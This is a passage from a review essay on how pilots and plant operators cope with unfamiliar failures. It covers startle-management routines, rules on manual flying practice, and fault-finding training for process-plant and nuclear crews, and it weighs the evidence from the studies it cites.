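The main objection to these routines is that they give pilots something else to do when they should be flying the aircraft. Landman and colleagues told the COOL group that flying came first, and all the pilots agreed. Yet when the cargo moved, eight pilots whose recordings survived let the nose rise too far, and five of them began calling out readings before they had recovered the aircraft. In *Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management Method in the Simulator*, the same research group suggests that pilots might need extensive training to judge when to start the routine.

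This probably explains only some of the errors. Four COOL pilots banked too steeply after the flap fault. The researchers had recordings of two of them, and neither had begun calling out readings before recovering. The COOL pilots also knew the experiment was about the routine, which may have made them too eager to use it.

Aviate-Breathe-Check (ABC), a later routine, is shorter than COOL and starts with controlling the aircraft. Piras (2022), in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, tested it with 13 trained pilots and 12 others and found no significant effect on flying, stress or mental effort. After sudden upsets, pilots used ABC more often than the earlier group had used COOL. ABC may be easier to use and may have removed the harm, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. It also provides no evidence that ABC keeps COOL's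 benefit for decisions.

Mike Gillen, the airline captain who had earlier tested pilots' basic instrument flying, went further and taught a routine that was mostly about flying the aircraft. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes how his crews learned to bring the nose to the horizon, set the power to 80% and level the wings before analysing the problem. Forty two-pilot crews flew either a high-altitude airspeed failure like that of Air France 447 or a landing-gear problem with fuel running low. In both scenarios, trained crews scored about 3.7 out of 5 and untrained crews about 2.6.

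The difference is large, but the trained crews also got a briefing and an hour of simulator practice that the others did not. The score for the airspeed failure combined handling with diagnosis, so we can't tell whether the trained crews understood the problem better or just flew better. Gillen found that identifying the problem was the most important factor in how well crews did in that scenario. If so, a routine that only steadies the aircraft leaves crews with the hardest part, which is working out what is wrong.

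### What pilots report from real flights

The best evidence from outside the simulator is a survey of 239 pilots, reported in *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025). The pilots worked at a large European airline that had taught a "reset" routine since 2017. The routine resembles the first step of Unload-Roll-Power, and the airline tells pilots to use it only once they have protected themselves and have the flight path under control.

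Of the 217 pilots who had been startled or surprised in flight, 85 had used the routine. Of those 85, 71 called it moderately or very useful, and the clearest benefit they reported was less stress. They most often checked on their colleague (71%) and took deep breaths (68%), while only 40% relaxed their muscles. Between 9% and 14% thought it had made things worse in some respect, such as their decisions or their awareness of the situation. The most common reason for not using it was unfamiliarity, partly because some pilots were recalling events from before the airline introduced it. The second most common was the need to act urgently.

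These answers are opinions, often about events from years earlier. Only about 7% of the airline's pilots replied, more than a third of them were instructors, and two of the researchers worked for the airline. Pilots who feel calmer may well believe they are thinking better. In the COOL trial, the trained pilots rated the routine highly, but their anxiety was no lower than the other group's.

Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which pilots find the routine hardest to use when they need it most. In the survey, pilots rated an aircraft upset as the most difficult case. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten pilots for *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*. One said, "I acted immediately and forgot to think". Another pointed out that people who don't realise they are surprised can't judge whether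 they need the routine. This is a serious limitation when failures develop without obvious signs, and it may be why pilots value checking on each other, since a colleague may notice first.

### Understanding, or time to use it

The routines seem to give pilots time and a wider view of the situation, but not a better understanding of the aircraft. COOL includes a step for forming a diagnosis, but pilots don't learn from it how a shift in weight affects the controls or which instruments share a sensor. Landman and colleagues had expected pilots to diagnose and plan with or without a routine, and they concluded from the pilots' comments that COOL's last two steps could be left out.

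In Rasmussen's terms, a routine is a rule for moving into knowledge-based behaviour. Like the stall recovery, it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the failure. But it can only help pilots apply knowledge they already have. If so, a routine should improve diagnosis most among pilots who understand the system well and do little for those who don't. Researchers could test this by teaching half of a group of pilots how a system fails, teaching a routine to half of those pilots and half of the others, then giving everyone the same unfamiliar fault.

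Pilots also need to keep the aircraft steady before they can safely pause to think. When the autopilot has disconnected, keeping it steady depends on how well they can still fly by hand.

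## What does required manual practice keep alive?

Airline pilots in the US must make three take-offs and three landings every 90 days. A long-haul pilot who did no more than that would fly by hand for about an hour a year, almost all of it near a runway and with the flight director on. US and European regulators encourage airlines to allow more practice, but neither sets an amount. The required flying probably maintains basic hand-flying skills, but it gives pilots almost no practice at navigating without a computer or working out which instrument is wrong, the tasks that gave the 747 pilots in Casner's study the most trouble.

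### Requirements and recommendations

The US rule on recent experience, in the eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, dates back to at least 1978. Pilots must make the required take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly or in a high-grade simulator. The simulator has to run as it would in normal flight, without jumping between positions. The text doesn't require pilots to switch off any automation.

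Pilots who miss the deadline have to make three more take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a take-off with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline may use. According to FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, this is routine for international relief pilots, who share the flying on long routes so that the crew can rest. Many make the required landings in a simulator.

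US airlines must also have pilots fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including the stalls and upsets covered in upset prevention and recovery training. The FAA's non-binding advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists these manoeuvres and suggests many others.

| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| On normal flights | three take-offs and landings in 90 days, which pilots may make in a simulator instead | hand-flying whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and possibly whole flights |
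| In the simulator | departures, arrivals and landings by hand; slow flight; stalls and upsets; unreliable airspeed; a take-off and an approach with one engine failed | surprise scenarios; failures of the hydraulics or flight controls; loss of all engines; an approach on raw data with an engine out |
| After a long absence | requalification | a policy for regaining manual skills after short absences too |

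The FAA wants captains to decide when to fly by hand, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises airlines against blanket rules such as never hand-flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. An earlier FAA safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), gave much the same advice.

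The existing quota of three landings in 90 days would have trouble meeting that standard. There seem to be no published data showing that pilots who make three are safer than those who make two, or less safe than those who make ten. The closest evidence is Ebbatson's finding that recent practice is linked to steadier flying, but he did not design his study to find a minimum amount of practice.

European regulators are more cautious about practice on passenger flights. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to include hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", in normal operations. EASA notes that the FAA's circular allows extensive manual flying on normal flights. EASA itself calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first, and says airlines should describe those conditions in their manuals. None of this is mandatory,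 and policies in Europe vary widely. Some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever they can below a certain height.

Little seems to have changed since. The US recency rule was still in force in July 2026. The International Civil Aviation Organization's flight operations panel discussed "automation dependency" in 2025, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP)* (Barsanti, 2026). Barsanti represents air traffic controllers on the panel and described only the topics that affect them, so his report doesn't show whether the panel is planning a rule.

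### Nobody was counting

Leaving the amount of practice to airlines and captains might work if somebody checked how much pilots get. In 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA could not tell how much they were getting. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, covered nine airlines picked at random from 81.

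Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand.

Two airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. One pilot who carried out official checks said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a check, to avoid making mistakes.

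The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and pointed to the simulator manoeuvres it had already made compulsory from 2019. The auditors replied that it hadn't explained how it knew these would be enough, and left the recommendation open. That was a fair objection, because a list of manoeuvres doesn't show how often pilots need to practise them. The 2022 circular urged airlines to check their policies against flight data and training results but did not require them to.

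More recently, Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy, surveyed training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines around the world. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. The sample is small, and managers who claim to know may be wrong.

### About an hour a year

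Flight data give a better idea of how much pilots fly by hand. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines hand-flew for less than five minutes per flight on average. The group says this agrees with the FAA's data. The five-minute average fits poorly with the FAA officials' estimate that automation is used 90% of the time, which would leave an hour of hand-flying on a ten-hour flight.

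The five-minute figure makes it possible to estimate what the minimum rule requires. Consider a long-haul pilot who does exactly what the rule demands:

- Three take-offs and landings every 90 days come to about 12 of each a year.
- The pilot flies by hand for five minutes per take-off and landing combined, the top of the range in the flight data.
- The flight director, the map display and the flight management computer stay on.
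- The pilot spends 800 hours a year in the air.

That makes 12 × 5 = 60 minutes a year by hand, or one minute in every 800. Those minutes include no navigation without aids, and no fault diagnosis unless something breaks.

| How the pilot meets the rule | Minutes by hand in the air | Minutes navigating without aids |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely in a simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Autopilot on from 500 feet after take-off until 500 feet before landing (about 2 minutes each time) | 24 | 0 |
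| Five minutes each time | 60 | 0 |
| As above, but with four 20-minute arrivals flown without flight director, map or navigation computer | up to 140 | 80 |

The second row uses 500 feet because, according to the auditors, the FAA bars autopilot use below that height after take-off unless it has approved a lower height. The total could be even lower, because many airliners can land automatically and the text of the recency rule doesn't exclude automatic landings.

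Required simulator sessions add a little practice. If pilots spend ten minutes on unreliable airspeed every 24 months, that averages five minutes a year, and they may know in advance which fault to expect. Most long-haul pilots also make more than the minimum number of take-offs and landings. A pilot who made three of each a month would fly by hand for about three hours a year, but would be following the flight director and so would get no practice at navigating unaided. Changing what pilots do on a few arrivals would therefore add more of the missing practice than any number of ordinary landings.

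### What following the flight director leaves out

"Flying by hand" covers several tasks, depending on what the pilot leaves switched on. The auditors' ordinary "manual" level is narrow, since the pilot moves the controls but follows the flight director and leaves automatic thrust on. "Full manual" means the flight director is off as well, and the auditors describe it as something pilots would do to avoid a collision or recover from a stall.

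Switching off more of the equipment gives the pilot more to work out:

1. **Flight director and map on.** The computer has worked out where the aircraft should go and what nose and bank angles will take it there. The pilot moves the controls to match.
2. **Flight director off.** The pilot also has to choose the nose angle, bank and, if automatic thrust is off, the power, and notice when they are not having the intended effect.
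3. **Map and navigation computer off.** The pilot also has to work out where the aircraft is, when to descend and what comes next.
4. **One instrument wrong.** The pilot also has to decide which readings to believe.

Most required landings can take place at the first level, which exercises mainly what Rasmussen called skill-based behaviour. Casner's pilots made most of their serious errors at the third and fourth levels. So the practice pilots get most often maintains a skill that seems to survive fairly well anyway. That practice is probably still worth having for precision, but an airline could double its pilots' hand-flying time without reducing their larger weakness at the third and fourth levels.

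In its 2022 circular, the FAA says raw-data flying may require "cognitive tasks" without the flight director, moving map or flight management system. It adds that pilots' manual errors in abnormal events tend to involve a deficiency in cognitive skills. Yet its list of combinations to practise on normal flights varies only the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, so an airline could follow the whole list and still never have pilots fly without the map. The FAA's best suggestion is a simulator exercise in which pilots hand-fly a visual approach from 20 miles out, with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. They have to judge the descent and speed as well as steer.

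The crash of an Asiana Airlines flight short of the runway in San Francisco in July 2013 shows why the distinction between hand-flying and monitoring matters. According to the auditors' summary, the NTSB found that the crew had misunderstood the aircraft's automation and let the speed fall because they were not monitoring it properly. Better hand-flying might have helped, but the crew first needed to notice that nothing was maintaining the speed.

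The other was a serious incident on a Swiss-registered aircraft that lost its autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report HB-IXP* found that the copilot could not keep flying the aircraft by hand, and that the captain could do so only to a limited extent on the standby instruments. The crew also fundamentally misunderstood what had failed and did not analyse the situation adequately. They had practised flying on raw data and standby instruments in the simulator, but could apply only part of what they had practised. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence against assuming that simulator practice will carry over to a real failure.

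### Other rules and other fields

The eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, which covers charter flights, is clearer than the airline rule about who has to do the flying. Captains carrying passengers must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls", a phrase the airline rule doesn't contain. But this is still practice at taking off and landing.

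The rule for private pilots who fly on instruments comes closer to requiring the missing skill. In the previous six months they must have flown at least six instrument approaches, practised holding (circling in a fixed pattern while waiting) and intercepted and tracked courses, according to RotatePilot's *14 CFR 61.57*, an unofficial guide. A pilot who falls behind has another six months to complete these tasks with a safety pilot on board, and after that needs a proficiency check. The tasks involve navigating, but the pilot can still use a map display and an autopilot for much of the work. A better rule would name both the task and the equipment to switch off.

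Some other professions teach an unaided method as a backup. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 because satellite navigation could fail or be attacked. Finding a ship's position from the stars exercises judgement as well as technique, because the navigator has to decide whether the result is plausible. But a course at the start of a career mostly establishes the skill, and officers who never use it afterwards will probably lose much of it.

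Bainbridge suggested letting process plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and providing a simulator where that would be absurd. This has an advantage over requiring a number of landings, because the operator would have to keep track of the whole process and see the results of each action. But operators who always choose when to take over, and always do so when the plant is running normally, get little practice at diagnosing faults.

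No one seems to have published outcome data for any of these approaches. The approaches are hard to compare by accident rate because private, charter and airline pilots fly different aircraft on different kinds of flight. A regulator could get much better evidence by having comparable pilots follow different practice rules for a year and then testing them all on the same unannounced failure.

### Should pilots practise with passengers on board?

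One objection to hand-flying on normal flights is that it adds risk for passengers who gain nothing from it that day. An autopilot holds height and speed more precisely than most pilots and leaves both pilots free to watch for other problems. EASA says pilots should understand when they must use automation, such as under a high workload or in congested airspace.

Crews can limit voluntary hand flying to easy conditions, such as clear weather and light traffic. The other pilot watches throughout, and the crew can switch the autopilot back on at any moment, which may be impossible after a real failure. This makes voluntary practice much safer than a first attempt in an emergency. Nobody knows how much practice reduces the danger of a later emergency, so its risks and benefits can't be compared exactly.

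Strict limits on hand-flying can leave pilots almost no practice, as happened at the airline whose pilots rarely encountered "low-threat" conditions. Opportunities to hand-fly have also shrunk for reasons unrelated to caution. Airlines must use the autopilot to keep aircraft safely separated in much of the airspace above 29,000 feet, and seven of the ten busiest US airports greatly increased their use of satellite-based arrival routes between 2010 and 2013.

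Pilots also have a personal reason to leave the automation on. Airlines analyse flight data for deviations in measures such as speed and height, and respondents to Advani's survey said pilots avoid hand-flying for fear that their deviations will show up. They also said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, although they have more need to build the skill. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept more variation from crews who are practising. EASA wants airlines to use the same data to weigh the benefits of manual flying against the drawbacks. But the data will show the drawbacks much more clearly, because a sloppy approach appears in them the same day, while the benefit may not appear for years. An airline that judged its policy only by these deviations would tend to cut back on practice.

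Practising in simulators removes the risk to passengers, and it is the only reasonable option for most faults. Advani warns that simulators are forgiving, and that real flights bring weather, fatigue and less predictable traffic that help pilots gain confidence. He may have a professional interest in the problem, but some evidence supports his view. FlightGlobal reports that UK investigators examined an incident in which a Boeing 737's autopilot disengaged as the crew broke off an approach to Aberdeen. They had not established a link with the pilots' lack of recent line flying, but called it "clearly a possibility". AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports that 92% of the pilots surveyed in 2019 by the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, said training should put more emphasis on unexpected changes between automatic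 and manual flight.

Normal flights give pilots frequent practice at handling a real aircraft, and simulators let them practise dealing with faults. Pilots could also practise navigation on normal flights at little extra risk, because they don't need to touch the controls. While the autopilot flies, one pilot could turn off the map on their own display and work out the aircraft's position and descent point from radio beacons and a chart. They could then check their answers against the map on the other pilot's display and see any mistake at once. An airline would have to test whether this distracts the crew from monitoring, and it should start in quiet parts of the flight.

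## Can fault-finding exercises teach people to diagnose unfamiliar faults?

Airline pilots can meet their hand-flying requirements for years without having to work out which instrument is wrong. Fault-finding exercises let trainees practise this. An instructor introduces a fault into a simulator, and the trainee has to find it. Most of the experiments simulated chemical plants or life-support systems, where real faults are too rare for operators to learn from. The results suggest that people can learn to find faults they have never met if they practise a general way of searching. Teaching them how the system works has often made no difference on its own.

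### Asking for one reading at a time

An operator can see hundreds of readings and alarms at once on a control-room panel. Duncan and Shepherd (1975) found in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* that some trainees recognised a fault from the pattern of alarms, while others checked the instruments one after another.

Recognising a pattern is quick and works well if the same fault has happened before. But an unfamiliar fault produces an unfamiliar pattern or, worse, one that looks like a fault the operator knows, as the high water level at Three Mile Island did.

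The withheld-information method stops trainees from relying on patterns. The instructor hides the whole panel and gives a reading only when the trainee asks for it. To ask a useful question, the trainee needs some idea of where the fault might be and what the reading would reveal. The instructor hears every question and can correct a poor search even if the trainee happens to reach the right answer. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, recommends judging trainees on both how they search and whether they find the fault. A trainee who has memorised the practice faults may score perfectly if judged only on results.

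The method hides information, so people have to collect it one item at a time, which is an unnatural way to search. Duncan and Shepherd had warned that this distorts any study of how people solve problems. In training, however, the purpose is to change how people search. Real operators see the whole panel, so Shepherd recommends moving trainees to a realistic simulator once they search well.

Duncan and Praetorius (1987), in *Knowledge Capture for Fault-Diagnostic Training*, used the same idea to check the trainers' own work. Trainers often build a course by interviewing experienced operators, who may leave out much of what they know. Duncan and Praetorius proposed testing the result by checking whether operators still ask coherent questions when "starved" of information, and whether beginners can understand the strategies that experts describe.

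### How a good question halves the possibilities

Some questions rule out far more causes than others. Suppose a plant pumps liquid from a tank to a reactor through a filter, a heat exchanger and a control valve, and the flow into the reactor has dropped. Engineers can work backwards from the symptom to its possible causes in a fault tree:

- Low flow into the reactor
  - Supply side
    - Tank: low level, or a blocked outlet
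    - Pump: worn parts, or a motor running slowly
  - Delivery side
    - Before the valve: a clogged filter, or a fouled heat exchanger
    - From the valve onwards: a valve stuck partly closed, or a blocked nozzle at the reactor

That makes eight causes. Assume for now that they are equally likely and that only one is present. A trainee who asks about the pressure just after the pump can rule out half of them. If the pump or the tank is at fault, the pressure there will be low. If something further along is blocking the flow, it will be high. When the real cause is a fouled heat exchanger, the search goes like this:

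| Reading the trainee asks for | Result | Causes left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Flow into the reactor is low | 8 |
| Pressure just after the pump | High | 4 (filter, exchanger, valve, nozzle) |
| Pressure just after the heat exchanger | Low | 2 (filter, exchanger) |
| Pressure between the filter and the exchanger | High | 1 (exchanger) |

If each question rules out half of the remaining causes, three questions are always enough to find the fault among eight equally likely causes. Checking the causes one by one would take 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven. The gap grows quickly with the size of the plant. With 64 equally likely causes, halving takes six questions, while checking one by one takes about 32 on average.

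Causes are rarely equally likely. If the filter is the cause half the time and the other seven causes share the remaining half equally, the trainee should check the filter first. That takes 2.4 questions on average instead of three. A good question therefore splits the probability in half, which doesn't always mean splitting the list in half.

This way of searching can also find a cause that isn't on the list. If a maintenance worker has left a rag in the inlet of the heat exchanger, the same three readings will lead the trainee to the exchanger, and the trainee will have to open only that part of the plant to look for the cause. A trainee who checked a list of known causes would rule out all eight and not know where to look next.

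The example assumes that the trainee can trust every gauge and that there is only one fault, but real faults often violate these assumptions. If the gauge after the pump sticks at a high reading, the trainee will spend the rest of the search on the wrong half of the plant. A sensible operator confirms the first answer with a different instrument before relying on it, although this adds a question to the search.

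Someone diagnosing a fault has to choose a series of tests, and each choice depends on the last result. Most laboratory research on diagnostic reasoning leaves out this kind of search. According to *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis*, many of the tasks ask people for a single judgement, such as the probability of a cause, and involve simpler systems.

### Plant theory against diagnostic rules

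Trainers still have to decide what to teach people before they start searching for faults. In 1977, Shepherd, Duncan and two colleagues compared three groups of trainees who learned to diagnose faults from a control panel. One group got no explanation of the plant, one learned the theory of how it worked, and one learned diagnostic rules.

All three groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the trainees taught diagnostic rules did best, and those taught theory did no better than those given no explanation. Testing only the practised faults would not have shown this difference.

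Shepherd's later paper describes a course of this type, which he and his colleagues developed for a large continuous process plant. Trainees learn between five and ten rules of thumb that link symptoms to types of fault, including these:

- Location: scan the panel to find where the disturbance probably started.
- Control: check whether the automatic controls in that area are working properly.
- Obstruction: if the controls are working, a high level in a vessel and a low flow out of it point to a blockage in the line.

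Trainees learn one rule, solve problems that need only that rule, and add the next when they have mastered it. The practice panels showed a still picture of the symptoms. The trainers first set up dials on magnetic instruments and projected the panel on a screen, and Shepherd later used a personal computer to imitate a modern control display. Such panels are much cheaper than a full simulator, so each trainee can work through many more faults. But trainees don't see the symptoms develop over time, and they need some practice on a moving simulation before they face a real plant.

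Trainees need to know something about the plant to use these rules. Shepherd explains that in a system that is not under pressure and has no loops feeding material back, symptoms travel forward from the fault, so the operator should look near the symptom that is furthest upstream. That advice would fail in the pumped line above, because a fouled heat exchanger raises the pressure all the way back to the pump. An operator who knows why symptoms usually travel forward can see when they won't. The trainees in Shepherd's course therefore learn how control loops work and how the parts of the plant connect before they learn any rules.

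Working experts also seem to rely on general search strategies. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, ed., 1986) is the final report of a Nordic project that drew on studies of electronics repair, petrochemical plants and aviation. Skilled troubleshooters in these fields had developed effective search strategies that did not come from formal theory, and they could use them on unfamiliar faults. Control room operators see too few serious faults to develop such strategies from experience, which is the main argument for teaching them.

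The Nordic project taught diagnostic rules to nuclear operators, who were very satisfied with a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered. The project's report concluded that more concentrated diagnostic training would significantly improve crews' ability to deal with such disturbances. That may well be right, but the operators' satisfaction is weak evidence for it, since pilots also liked startle routines that did not improve their diagnosis.

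### Principles, procedures and unfamiliar faults

Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, ran a cleaner test of what theory adds. Participants used PLANT, a computer simulation, to control the flow of fluid through a series of tanks connected by valves. They tried to produce as much as possible while equipment failed. All four groups received the same minimal instructions. One group got nothing else, one also got procedures for running the plant, one got the principles governing how its parts affect one another, and one got both. This design separates the effect of principles from that of procedures.

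The people with procedures kept the plant steadier. Learning the principles did not make people better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures, where theory ought to help most, and neither did having the procedures. The procedures were guidelines for operating the plant, and unlike Shepherd's rules, they did not teach a way of searching for faults.

In *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (2007), Hockey, Sauer and Wastell reported a result more favourable to teaching theory. They trained two groups for six hours on a simulation of the system that keeps a spacecraft cabin's air breathable, emphasising how the system worked for one group and procedures for the other. Both groups then ran the system for three hours with familiar and unfamiliar faults, and with loud noise during the middle hour to add stress. Researchers usually cite the experiment for its finding that the group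 whose training emphasised how the system worked handled unfamiliar faults better.

*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) reports an earlier experiment by the same three researchers on how long such training lasts. In it, 25 people learned to run a similar life-support simulation, again by being taught either procedures or how the system works. The type of training changed how people managed the system but made little difference to how well they controlled it. Eight months later, 17 of them were tested again without having practised in between. The researchers expected a general decline in performance but did not find one.

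That is encouraging, because most experiments on diagnosis test people within hours or days. But the eight people who did not return may have remembered less, and 17 people divided between two kinds of training are too few to show which kind has longer-lasting effects. The participants had also trained extensively, so the result may not apply to someone who has taken a one-day course.

### Why does theory so often fail to help?

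Learning plant theory did not help trainees with unfamiliar faults in 1977, and neither did learning the principles in Morris and Rouse's experiment. This is surprising because operators should need theory most for knowledge-based behaviour, when no rule fits. There are three plausible explanations.

**People had not practised using the theory.** Someone can know that a blockage raises the pressure upstream and still not think to ask for that pressure. Like Bainbridge, Shepherd thinks theory needs exercises, and he criticises courses that teach all the theory before any practice. Hockey's result fits this explanation, because people spent six hours with the system while they learned how it worked. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes an experiment by Kessel and Wickens, on another kind of work, that also fits. People who had learned to control a system by hand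 were better at monitoring it afterwards than people who had only practised monitoring it under automatic control. The first group had apparently learned which cues mattered by acting on the system and seeing how it responded.

The autopilot training with hints also fits, since it improved pilots' diagnosis but not their quiz scores.

**The experiments may have been too short.** Theory might help only once people have had time to absorb it or have forgotten their procedures. The evidence for this is weak. Hockey's longer training did produce a benefit, but the experiment differed from Morris and Rouse's in so many other ways that its length may not be the reason. Sauer's eight-month test was a good chance to see the benefit, but people's control of the system hardly declined, so they had forgotten little that theory could make up for. Nobody can rule out a benefit that appears after several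 years.

Shepherd's rules improved diagnosis of new faults because they were general. "Find where the disturbance started" is good advice for almost any fault, including one that nobody has listed. Morris and Rouse's procedures covered the running of the plant, so they helped with that but did not improve diagnosis of new faults. The two experiments used the same kind of contrast but taught quite different things under similar names.

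The data are consistent with trainees needing both general rules and practice in using them. Shepherd's successful trainees had a method for using their knowledge, while those taught theory had to invent one themselves. The 1977 result therefore shows that trainers shouldn't expect people to work out a search strategy from a lecture on the plant, but it is poor evidence that understanding is useless for diagnosis.

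None of the experiments fully separates these explanations. Researchers could do so by giving all trainees the same theory and hours of practice, and varying only whether they learned search rules and whether they had to ask for each reading. As with varied practice, researchers would need to test the trainees on several new faults, some in a part of the plant that never came up in training.

### Nuclear crews beyond their procedures

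Those experiments mostly used people working alone on simplified systems. In nuclear power stations, by contrast, trained crews follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. Some people in the industry thought operators only needed to follow the steps, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored a study to find out whether that was true.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews at two American plants in full control-room simulators. Up to 11 crews at each plant faced two emergencies, which the researchers designed so that the written procedures did not fully cover them. The exercises were part of the crews' regular retraining, and most crews had four or five members. The researchers analysed 38 cases.

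In one case, radioactive water from the reactor leaked backwards into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, and the tank burst. Later a pipe burst in a neighbouring building. With symptoms in two places, a crew could easily conclude that there were two leaks. At the first plant, the relevant step was only to "identify and isolate the leakage", with no explanation of how.

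An alarm on the residual heat removal system sounded just before or as the reactor shut down, along with many other alarms. What followed depended heavily on whether the crew noticed it:

- All five crews that noticed the alarm checked that system's pressure and temperature, and four of them identified a problem there early.
- Of the six crews that missed it, four did not find the problem until an instructor, playing an operator in the other building, telephoned with a strong clue or simply told them.
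- The remaining two crews had no such call. One asked where the water in the burst tank could have come from, used the plant diagrams to trace each possible source, and then found the missed alarm on a printout. The other never found the faulty system.

Much like a trainee in the withheld-information method, the crew with the printout started from an unexplained symptom, listed its possible causes and chose what to look at next. Finding a real leak early might have let a crew close it off before the pipe burst, after which that was no longer possible.

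By the end, eight of the 11 crews had one explanation that covered all the symptoms. Two still believed there were two separate leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong with the system. Three of the successful crews had begun with an implausible explanation, and in each case someone other than the person who had suggested it proposed the better one. People may find it hard to give up their own explanation, so crews benefit if their members say what they think is happening. Goodstein's report likewise recommended training operators to explain their reasoning aloud, because communication often broke down in complex situations.

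The second plant had a procedure for this type of leak, but eight of the nine crews analysed could not reach it by following the steps. The step that would have led them there depended on radiation in the neighbouring building, and the radiation appeared only after they had passed that step or taken another route. Five crews still realised early that they did not have an ordinary leak inside containment, because pressure and humidity there had risen less than they expected. Crews can notice such a difference only if they know what to expect, and they can't get that knowledge from a list of alarms.

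The other emergency showed that crews also need to understand why a procedure contains a particular step. The reactor lost the water supply that carries away its heat, while a valve elsewhere leaked. At one plant, crews that restored the water had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the water off again. Most of these crews correctly skipped those steps. At the other plant, crews were allowed to start a safety system if conditions got worse, but most did not realise they could, and most waited until conditions reached a set limit at which the procedures required it.

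Roth and colleagues estimated that about 10% of crews had difficulty, since at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem in each version of the emergencies. That estimate seems slightly low, because three of the 11 crews in the first leak did not reach a complete explanation. However, all the crews kept the simulated plant safe. Strictly following the procedures alone would eventually have prevented serious damage to the reactor core, but conditions would have become considerably worse first.

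The study is good evidence that experienced crews need to diagnose faults even when they have detailed procedures, but it did not test any training. The researchers recommended that operators learn how the plant's systems affect one another, which goals matter most and how to pursue them, and the logic behind the procedures. They also suggested exercises in telling apart situations that look alike, such as a leak and the normal drop in pressure as a reactor cools. *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994), a companion report, covers training. Showing that the exercises work would require giving them to some crews and ordinary retraining to others, then putting all the crews through the same unfamiliar emergency.

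### Refreshing a skill that people rarely use

People trained to diagnose faults have to retain the skill through long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Two experiments with 68 people each compared four refreshers for people who had learned to start up a simulated process plant. Practising the start-up again and having to demonstrate it each helped people retain the skill, although the demonstration took more mental effort. Rehearsing the steps mentally and taking a test on them each helped people retain their knowledge of the procedure.

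These results are useful for start-ups, which follow a known sequence, but they don't show that a refresher preserves the ability to find an unfamiliar fault. Frank and Kluge (2017) treat keeping a skill and using it to solve a new problem as separate questions. Earlier research had linked general mental ability and memory to how well people keep a skill, and Frank and Kluge investigated whether these abilities also matter when people have to adapt it.

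A more recent review of 58 studies on how complex cognitive skills fade (Ruhr University Bochum, 2022) reports that feedback during initial training and tools that guide learners' eyes to the relevant information help people retain such skills, and that even small refreshers have an effect. People with more ability, motivation and experience were more likely to keep a skill and to apply it in new situations. Comparing volunteers with everyone else is therefore a risky way to judge a refresher, since the volunteers are probably more motivated.

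Testing people long after training is practical. Kluge, Ritzmann and colleagues (*The interaction of drill and practice and error training with individual differences*) had 38 people spend five hours learning to run a simulated process, either through drills or through training in which they made errors and learned from them. They came back nine weeks later for a 70-minute test. Experiments on diagnostic rules could use the same schedule and test trainees on faults they had not seen.

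Plants could also combine refreshers with testing at little cost. Once a month, an instructor with plant diagrams and symptom cards could spend a few minutes giving each operator an unfamiliar fault, revealing a reading only when the operator asked for it. Because the fault would be new every time, the record of questions would show whether the operator could still search well. An operator who began asking more questions to find the fault would need more practice. The instructor should include some faults with a broken gauge or two causes, since otherwise operators may learn to trust the first reading too much.

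Trainees in fault-finding exercises already know there is a fault to find, and better questions can't remove that limitation. Six of the 11 nuclear crews went wrong before the search began because they missed an alarm among many others, even though they were in a simulator and probably expected trouble. To practise noticing a fault, people have to encounter one during ordinary work, when they are not looking for it.

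## What do unannounced drills add?

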